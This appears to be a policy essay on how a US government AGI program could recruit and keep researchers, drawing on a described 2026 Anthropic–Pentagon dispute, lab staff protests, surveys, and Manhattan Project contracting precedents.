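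China also wants to recruit foreign AI researchers who work in the United States. Just Security describes a state recruitment program, Qiming, and efforts to attract leading researchers with no previous ties to China. China's travel limits weaken its offer, because someone who goes back may not be free to leave again. A US ban would partly offset this. Foreign researchers who leave also take what they know about training models, so excluding them might pass on more of a lab's methods than employing them would.

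For these reasons, a citizens-only rule for a whole program would probably do more harm than good. A better rule would give only a small, closely vetted group access to the complete weights and open the other jobs to anyone who passed a lighter check. This would work only if the government left much of the research unclassified, which the program's supporters might not accept.

The United States could also change foreign researchers' legal status, as Britain did when it made Otto Frisch a citizen so that he could work at Los Alamos. The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets officials grant permanent residence for national security reasons to as many as 100 people a year, including family members. Congress could raise that number for AI researchers. A green card would exempt a researcher from the deemed-export rules on the day she got it. To work in a classified facility, she would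 normally still need to become a citizen, which usually takes another five years.

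## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026, the company had been suing the Pentagon for three months. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The dispute bears on recruitment because hundreds of people at rival labs publicly sided with Anthropic, and many of them were worried about their own government. A state AGI program would ask some of them to build a far more powerful system for that government, with no company in between to refuse uses they objected to.

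### What each side wanted

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. From July 2025 it also had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in all of the department's AI contracts. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for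 the Pentagon's unclassified systems, Scientific American reported.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argues that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thinks autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it did not accept.

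Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The Pentagon objected that a supplier wanted a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

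Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. By then, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the Pentagon had used Claude.

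Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the general case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but thinks the military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a system it depends on. This is a reasonable worry for a commander in the middle of an operation, but a less convincing reason to reject these two exceptions, since by Parnell's account the Pentagon wanted neither use. The exceptions would have caused it little trouble beyond arguments with a supplier about what counts as mass surveillance.

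### Threats, designations and rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, pointing out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security in one threat and its product as essential to national security in the other.

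The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He formalized the designation in early March under two laws. On March 4, after Hegseth had signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each law.

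Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. The company cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it.

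On September 25 the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader 2018 law. As Bot Mutiny explains, the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to make it fail, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the judges did not expect the Pentagon to keep using an old one forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between the Secretary's terms and a designation.

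The courts could reach different results on the designations because the two laws define the risk differently. But the courts can't both be right about the motive. Lin found that the government retaliated against speech, while the majority in Washington found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

| Government action | Latest ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the older, narrower law | Struck down in August | No effect unless a higher court revives it |
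| Designation under the 2018 law | Upheld in September | In force |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Blocked in August | Agencies may use Claude but don't have to |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Blocked in August | No effect unless a higher court revives it |
| Use of the Defense Production Act | None | Hegseth never carried out the threat |

Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It filed the petition on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive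 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Other parts of the government were friendlier to Anthropic. In April senior White House officials had discussed working with Amodei on the company's Mythos model, and news reports described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use it.

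### How lab staff responded

Google's employees had won a similar fight in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Google removed the language on weapons from its AI principles in 2025. A source told Fortune (2026) that the company had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest, which made it harder for staff to organize.

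| Protest | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | An end to the contract |
| Letter to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, February 2026 | More than 100 Google AI employees | Anthropic's two limits for Google's Gemini models |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February and March 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | That both companies refuse the same two uses |
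| Court brief for Anthropic, March 2026 | 38 employees of AI companies | A ruling against the government |
| Letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | More than 580 Google employees at first | No classified military work at all |

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" gained signers quickly. The Decoder counted about 225, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. After the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the number at nearly 1,000.

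The April letter went further, and its signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents and some senior researchers at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google couldn't monitor what the Pentagon did with its models on classified networks, which have no connection to the outside. They also wrote that AI systems can "centralize power" and make mistakes, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported. This protest is the most relevant to a state AGI program, because such a program would do most of its work in secret.

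Google signed a deal for classified networks anyway, and the news came out within about a day of the letter. The deal lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that he felt ashamed to work there.

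Few people are known to have left. Fortune (2026) names one, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI. The 2018 Google protest succeeded, but it had about four times as many signers and some resignations, and Google was less interested in military contracts then. The later protests show that a lab's management can now override several hundred objectors. But a state program would have to persuade such people to join, and even those who failed to stop Google's contract could refuse.

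Anthropic's employees had less reason to petition, since their company had already refused. Amodei wrote to them on February 27 that the safety terms OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon were "safety theater". The message leaked, and he apologized for it in a later Anthropic statement, which also repeated that operational decisions belong to the military. The dispute does not seem to have hurt the company's hiring much, given how fast its research staff has grown.

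Support for the Pentagon came mostly from outside the labs' research staff. Sam Altman, whose company took the contract that Anthropic refused, appeared to criticize firms that act on their dislike of whoever is in power. In the Washington case, former judges, retired officers and technology trade groups filed briefs for Anthropic, while the docket shows one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer. No staff letter supporting the Pentagon got comparable attention. This is weak evidence about how many employees agreed with the Pentagon, because employees content with their employer's contract have no need to write a letter.

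### What researchers are afraid of

A petition can show the minimum number of people who hold a view, but not what share of their colleagues agree. A thousand signers are about half a percent of the workforce at Google's parent company, and most of that workforce doesn't work on AI. Some who agreed may have kept quiet because they feared their managers. About half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" withheld their names.

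Surveys are better for estimating what share of people hold a view, though their respondents also choose whether to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest, with responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to something as bad as human extinction. About 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, which could have been about China, the US government, or both. The respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

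Two smaller surveys asked about the military. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers, who had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics. In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the American AI professionals they surveyed felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Researchers' objections therefore depend heavily on how the military would use AI, and Anthropic also based its limits on use.

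All three surveys predate the dispute, and none focuses on frontier labs or asks researchers to rank China against the other dangers. Nobody can therefore say what share of the people a program would want to hire hold each view in the table. The second and third columns are inferences from each view, not survey results.

| Main worry | Likely view of a state AGI program | What could make them more willing |
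|---|---|---|
| China will get AGI first | A reason to join, if the program would be faster or more secure than the labs | Evidence that China is close behind |
| People will lose control of AI | A reason to refuse a sprint | A real power to slow down or stop |
| Their own government will misuse AI | A reason to refuse | Limits on use that courts would enforce |
| None of these is urgent | A job like any other | Pay, computing power and interesting problems |

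Barnett and Scher belong in the second row because they think such a program is too dangerous. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to the last row. They expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier technologies did, and doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to plan for. People like them might be the easiest to hire on ordinary terms, but they would be the least likely to accept hardship to win a race.

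Many people hold more than one of these fears. Amodei writes of defeating "our autocratic adversaries" in the same statement where he refuses the Pentagon's terms. A recruiter who asked only whether a researcher wanted America to stay ahead of China would have expected Amodei to accept those terms.

### Staff who already accept a race

A government may not need to convince lab researchers that competing with China matters. Amodei writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it has lobbied for strong chip export controls. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its employees know this and still work there. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" objected to two uses of their models but did not ask their companies to give up defense work or stop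 competing with China.

On this argument, many researchers have already accepted the premise of a state AGI program, and a government only has to offer better terms. This is partly right, because someone who thought the race itself was wrong would find it hard to work at a company that talks about it this way. But people also stay at labs for the stock, the colleagues or the research. Others stay because they expect someone to build AGI anyway and would rather a careful company did it.

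Even a sincere belief in the race gives a researcher only a limited reason to change jobs. If she thinks her lab's work already keeps America ahead, the program must let her contribute more than she can in her current job. A physicist at the radar laboratory in 1943 was in the same position. In the staffing inequality, belief in the race raises the value of both the program and the outside option, so her decision depends on the difference between them.

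### Whether a clear enemy would bring researchers in

A war with China, or a major attack carried out with AI, might end the disagreement by making the danger so plain that researchers volunteered. Franck and Szilard had no quarrel with the government while Germany was the enemy.

The 2026 dispute offers a small test of whether war makes researchers willing to do military work, because the United States was fighting at the time. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited "an active military conflict". Less than three weeks later, hundreds of Google employees asked their company to refuse classified military work. This shows that a limited war doesn't automatically make researchers willing. It is poor evidence about a war with China, because such a war could threaten American cities and the labs already regard China as their main rival.

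Such a war would probably persuade many people who now hesitate, including some who distrust the government but fear defeat more. But the program would also lose some of its best candidates, because researchers from China would come under suspicion. The war would also make staying at a lab more worthwhile, since the government would presumably give the labs urgent defense work, and researchers could help without moving to a secret site.

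The effect of an AI-enabled attack would depend on whom people blamed. If Chinese forces used their own model to shut down American power grids, the case for a crash program would be strong. If criminals did it with weights stolen from an American lab, people could conclude that such models need military protection, as Aschenbrenner argues, or that nobody should have trained them. If an AI system did serious damage without anyone's orders, many researchers would probably want to stop building. There is already an organized movement to stop. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

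A researcher who took that view after a disaster might still work for the government, investigating what went wrong or helping to keep AI systems under control. But she would join something like Britain's AI Security Institute, not a program meant to reach AGI first.

Unity after an attack may not last either. Americans' trust in their government jumped after September 11, 2001, but much of the increase was gone within about a year. A crisis might therefore give a program enough volunteers to start but not enough goodwill to keep them for the two or three years the work could take. By then, the volunteers would have the same reasons to stay or leave as the physicists of 1945, and their former labs would also want them back.

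A program of a few hundred people does not need the whole field's support. If 3,000 researchers were qualified and 10% of them wanted to join, it could fill 300 posts, and a crisis might easily produce that many volunteers. But a sprint against China would attract the researchers who fear China most and put off those who worry about losing control of AI or about how the government will use it. The program would then be short of the people most likely to notice that a model was unsafe, or to object when an official wanted to use it anyway.

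## Contracting with the labs or taking them over

A government could avoid much of this recruiting by leaving researchers with their current employers, as the Manhattan Project mostly did. The peak workforce Wellerstein describes was on contractors' payrolls. According to the Manhattan District's personnel history, the District never had more than 4,976 enlisted soldiers, including guards and service troops.

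Before the war, the armed forces had usually run their own arsenals or bought weapons from companies that owned their factories. Groves combined the two. The government owned the sites at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and companies or universities ran them. These contractors recruited their own people and set pay subject to the Manhattan District's approval. When a contractor couldn't find enough workers, the District asked the federal manpower agencies for help.

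### What the wartime contractors did

The University of California employed the staff of Los Alamos and bought its equipment, but it hardly directed the work. Seidel (1992) suggests in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* that the contract was an afterthought, because the project had already chosen the site, the equipment and many of the scientists. Groves wanted to design the bomb under military control, but some of the scientists would only work for a civilian employer, so the university was brought in as a compromise. Groves told its president, Robert Sproul, that he was having trouble getting good people, since most were already doing war work and, as civilians, could choose their jobs. Making the university the legal employer was therefore partly a way to recruit scientists.

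Robert Underhill, who negotiated for the university's governing board, agreed to the contract in February 1943 without knowing what the laboratory was for. He understood that it would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. The university had nobody at Los Alamos with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's.

The chemical company DuPont had a much larger role. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of August 1945, Smyth describes how the company divided the plutonium work with the University of Chicago. DuPont designed and built a pilot plant at Oak Ridge, which Chicago ran, and designed, built and ran the full-scale plant at Hanford. Chicago supplied the nuclear physics and had to approve the final designs. DuPont also lent the university experienced industrial engineers, some of whom were to take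 what they learned to Hanford.

Groves contracted with DuPont, an organization that already knew how to hire and build. DuPont hired more than 50,000 workers for Hanford and found many of the chemists and engineers in its own research center, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. The Army could hardly have recruited such a staff one person at a time.

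DuPont had not wanted the job. After the First World War, critics had accused it of encouraging war to sell gunpowder, and its president, Walter Carpenter, expected the same charge again. He also feared an accident that might devastate the area around the plant. Groves persuaded the company in late 1942 by telling its executives that President Roosevelt considered the work essential.

DuPont gave up all profit and patent rights, which protected its reputation, and asked the government to protect it against losses. Roosevelt initialed a letter under which the government accepted responsibility for the unusual hazards. Groves recalls, in a passage that Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* reproduces, that the contract included a one-dollar fee "for purely legal reasons". The government paid all the costs, and Smyth writes that DuPont had to return any unspent allowance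 for overheads.

The University of California made little from its war research either. An accounting study found that the government had paid it $2.5 million more for overhead than the university expected to need. It could charge half of the excess to pensions, and it returned the rest.

A contractor could also leave without closing the plant. When General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont on September 1, 1946, it kept DuPont's pay rates and nearly all its personnel policies, but not its pension plan, so workers who stayed had much the same jobs. This is a useful precedent for a takeover, though Hanford's workers had no valuable stock to lose.

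The University of California also wanted to leave after the war. Sproul said he would be "very happy" to be rid of bomb making, plutonium and New Mexico. But Ernest Lawrence, the university's leading physicist, was seeking $9.6 million from the Atomic Energy Commission for a new particle accelerator. The university kept the contract, and Lawrence got the accelerator. Almost fifty years after Los Alamos opened, Seidel wrote there that the university still did not direct the laboratory's work in any meaningful way.

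The government still uses a contractor to run Los Alamos. In 2018 the Department of Energy awarded the contract to Triad National Security, a company whose members include the University of California (*Contract Award No. 89233218CNA000001*).

DuPont took a second one-dollar contract in 1950, to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the company was again reluctant, partly because federal antitrust lawyers had filed three suits to break it up. A newspaper columnist complained that Washington was trying to make DuPont bigger and smaller at the same time. Anthropic could make a similar complaint about 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted it while other agencies were starting to use its newest model.

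### Four arrangements for the frontier labs

| Arrangement | Who would employ researchers | What would hold them | What could make them leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with separate labs | The same labs | Their present pay, stock and colleagues | New security rules or military uses they oppose |
| Public-private partnership with allies | The labs, on a shared project | Company profits and the largest computers | Strict vetting and secrecy |
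| Merger under state direction | One combined company | The lack of a rival American lab | A bad deal on their old stock |
| Nationalization | A federal agency or public laboratory | Belief in public ownership, or no better offer | Civil-service pay and the loss of their stock |

The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes a light version of contracting in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Operation Warp Speed sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The US government paid for and coordinated much of the work, but the drug companies kept their scientists. Laye wants the government to set targets for AI labs, coordinate their computing power and protect them from spies.

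Laye cites a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts, who doubted that the government could directly manage such scattered and specialized talent. He says the exercise confirmed that a new Manhattan Project isn't feasible. The opinions of 11 people can't confirm that, and their doubts apply less to the original project than he implies, since Groves also left most of the specialists with contractors.

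Contracts are the easiest arrangement for researchers to accept, but a lab would struggle to copy DuPont's terms. DuPont's engineers worked mainly for salaries, which the government reimbursed, so they lost little when the company gave up profits and patents. Researchers at frontier labs get much of their pay in stock, and investors would probably mark down a lab's shares if it gave up profits and patents on its most important work. A fall of one third would cost the researcher in the earlier example, who has 90,000 unvested shares worth $150 each, $4.5 million. Some of her colleagues would then leave for labs that had not signed. To keep the staff, the government would do better to pay the lab a normal profit.

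The government could also limit secrecy to a few of a lab's staff, so that most would not have to work in a classified facility. Most military technology comes from an open industrial base, and only the last few steps are secret. Similarly, a lab could train a general model much as it does now, while a small cleared team adapted it for the military. But this would not satisfy officials who think the general model is itself the dangerous part, because a thief who copied it could adapt it too.

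*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a more ambitious plan, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. It compares this to the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allied countries share the costs. Allies would bring money, chip factories and researchers. British and Canadian specialists could take part as partners, without each needing an exception as foreigners, though the computers would be in the United States and its security agencies would decide who could use them.

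Belfield thinks the government would have to let the companies profit from the project, because it would need their willing help. He also expects strict security to seriously hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Staff might have to disclose their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits to investigators, and get permission to attend a conference abroad. They would work in windowless rooms that he compares to shipping containers, without their own phones or laptops and perhaps without tools such as Slack.

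Belfield doubts that any lab would impose the strictest rules on itself unless its competitors had to do the same. If every lab imposed them, a researcher could no longer escape the rules by changing labs. She would have to put up with them, go abroad or leave frontier research.

The later stages of his plan would do more to keep researchers. If a pilot project went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might for a time sell their most advanced AI chips only to the partnership. A researcher could still resign, but no rival could offer her enough chips to train a leading model. One of the most useful conditions for wartime recruitment was that no private employer wanted the same work done, and the plan would recreate that condition without drafting anyone. It wouldn't keep researchers who were ready to retire or happy to work on smaller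 models.

A merger of American labs, which Aschenbrenner expects, would also remove most of the rivals competing for researchers. A single management could decide where each researcher was most useful, as Conant did in 1943. But it could not easily stop people from leaving for a startup or a foreign lab. California, where most of the frontier labs are, voids almost all noncompete agreements.

The terms of a merger would also determine how much each lab's employees lost. The labs would have to agree on what a share in each was worth in the new company, and staff at a lab that did badly in those negotiations would have a reason to leave on the first day. Staff at every lab would want to know whether the new company could grow like a private one or whether the government would cap its profits. If it did cap them, the government would have to compensate staff with cash or other terms.

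Nationalization is the most far-reaching option. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that if the two companies fail in the financial markets, Congress should turn their research into something like national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. They would pay researchers on civil-service terms, and say that anyone who isn't satisfied can leave for a private lab, if any can still afford to pay more.

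That condition matters a great deal. In a crash deep enough to sink both companies, their stock would be worth little and other labs would probably be cutting jobs too, so a secure public salary could look attractive. So far the market has not rejected Anthropic. If the government nationalized it now on civil-service pay, Google and Meta could hire its best people within weeks.

Schneier and Sanders also want national laboratories whose researchers are on civil-service pay. Contractors run most of the existing national laboratories, so the scientists there are not on that pay scale. If Congress followed the existing model, it could pay researchers far more than Schneier and Sanders intend. They are also not proposing a state AGI program. They call the goal of replacing people with AGI fanciful and antisocial, and would limit how much computing power goes into training. This might appeal to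 researchers who dislike the race, but those who came to build AGI would have less reason to stay.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for nationalization without waiting for a crash. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a handful of oligarchs can't be trusted with it. He praises Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and condemns those who keep building a technology that they think might kill everyone.

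A researcher who mainly distrusts her company's owners might stay on after nationalization for Ackerman's reasons. Coxon objected to the danger, which a change of owner would not remove unless the government also slowed the work. If the government took over the labs to speed up the work, it would mostly keep the people Ackerman condemns.

The government would also have to decide what to do about employees' stock. Belfield thinks nationalization unlikely because the state would have to pay trillions of dollars for the companies or seize them, which would bring fierce legal and political opposition. If the government paid the market price, employees would get cash for the shares they already own and could afford to quit. To keep them, it could replace their unvested stock with cash, paid on the original vesting dates. At Anthropic's offer price, that would cost about $85 billion, or $28 billion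 a year over three years. The yearly cost for this one lab's employees would be nearly a quarter of the annual budget in Berg and Ho's smaller estimate. Limiting the promise to researchers would be cheaper, but the people who run the computers would know they had been excluded.

### Running a lab after a takeover

Even if the government could buy the labs, it might run them badly. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* in response to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Among the constraints he lists on the American government is that it cannot nationalize the AI companies and then run them effectively. He states this in one line without arguing for it.

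Schneier and Sanders point out that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. If the government took over a lab, most of what it bought would therefore be the ability to make the next model, which depends on people who are free to leave. Its managers would have to decide quickly which unproven experiments to back, and answer to Congress for the ones that failed. The government also has little recent experience with takeovers. Belfield writes that it has shown hardly any interest in large nationalizations or state-run projects for decades.

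A government-owned laboratory can recover from losing its leaders. Los Alamos, which the government has owned since 1943, lost all its division leaders within months of the war's end and recovered. But a contractor ran it, and no other country had a bomb in 1946. An AI lab that needed a year to rebuild after losing its leaders could fall well behind its competitors.

Cowen is probably right about a federal agency that puts frontier researchers on civil-service pay. His argument is weaker if the government buys a lab and hires a contractor that leaves pay and management mostly alone, as General Electric did at Hanford. The government would not have to run the lab day to day, but it would also have less control, and control may have been its reason for buying the lab.

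Mass resignations would be a much weaker objection to a takeover if AI systems could design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. The government could then take over a lab's computers and latest model without needing to keep most of its researchers.

The workshop that Laye cites in the Washington Examiner imagined an automated researcher that could make ten years of progress in one. In July 2025, Laye was certain that the government could get one built within a year by coordinating the work properly. He did not explain who would check the system's output.

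The number of people such a system could replace depends partly on how easy its work is to check. In some AI research, checking is easy. For example, an agent can time a program it has tried to speed up, or measure how well a model predicts text after changing how the model learns. A government with enough computers could let agents run thousands of these experiments with few people watching.

Someone has to decide which experiments are worth running, and no automatic test can settle that. The government would also need people who understood the model and the system that coordinated the agents, so it would have to keep more people than just the researchers in charge of the experiments.

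Work that is mostly right can save an expert a lot of time if she knows which parts are wrong, but it is much less useful to an official who doesn't. A government that kept the computers but lost the staff could have plenty of results and hardly anyone able to judge them.

A lab could ask other models to review the results, but models trained in similar ways may share blind spots, so a lab that relied on them could miss mistakes. Its managers might discover a mistake only after spending months of computing time on it.

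These limits may not last. A government that seized a lab would also get its unreleased models, and a program lasting two or three years would probably get better models still. But until agents can choose good experiments and catch their own mistakes, a government might run a lab with fewer researchers and engineers, though it would still need some.

### A smaller staff that is harder to replace

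A smaller staff would solve part of the recruiting problem. A government that needed 20 experts instead of 300 could look for the few who wanted the job. It could also afford them. Paying 20 people $75 million a year each, the highest rate reported in Meta's campaign, would cost $1.5 billion, or 1.2% of Berg and Ho's smaller budget.

It would also depend more on each of them. Suppose a lab has 20 essential systems, such as the one that prepares training data, and each expert has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If *m* people understand each system, and they decide independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one system loses all its experts is

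1 − (1 − 0.2ᵐ)²⁰.

| Experts per system | Total experts | Chance of losing all the experts on some system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 3% |
| 2 | 40 | 56% |
| 1 | 20 | 99% |

Agents could reduce the harm from a departure by explaining the system to a successor, and a lab could pay for spare experts. But real departures aren't independent. A new security rule or an unpopular order could lead several people to quit at once, so even the team of 80 is less safe than the table suggests.

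The experts who remained would know how hard they were to replace. When 300 people share the work, a manager can usually refuse one person's demands and reassign her tasks, but the only person who understands how a model's training went wrong last spring can ask for almost anything, including a say in how the government uses the model. Officials who automated a lab to escape its staff's bargaining power might instead concentrate that power in a few people, who would keep it until the agents no longer needed expert supervision.

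At that point the government would also lose people who might object. A large staff limits what a leader can do, because many people see the orders and some may refuse, resign or tell someone outside. If each employee had a 1% chance of objecting openly to a dangerous order, the chance of at least one objection would be 95% with a staff of 300 and 18% with a staff of 20. The figure for the smaller staff would probably be even lower, since a government would choose those 20 partly for their willingness to go along.

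AI agents might refuse some orders themselves. But whoever controls their training could change that, and the public might never learn of it. Belfield suggests other protections against the dangers of secrecy, including a culture of internal debate, strong protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. The first two need people inside the program, and Congress and the courts often depend on an insider to tell them that something is wrong.

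During the war, hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project could have objected, because officials hid its budget from the vice president and most of Congress. Even the University of California had to trust its own professors at Los Alamos to judge whether the work was proper. That left the project's scientists to raise objections, and some did. The Franck Report and Szilard's petition made the case against a surprise attack while there was still time to consider it, but they did not stop the bombing of Hiroshima.
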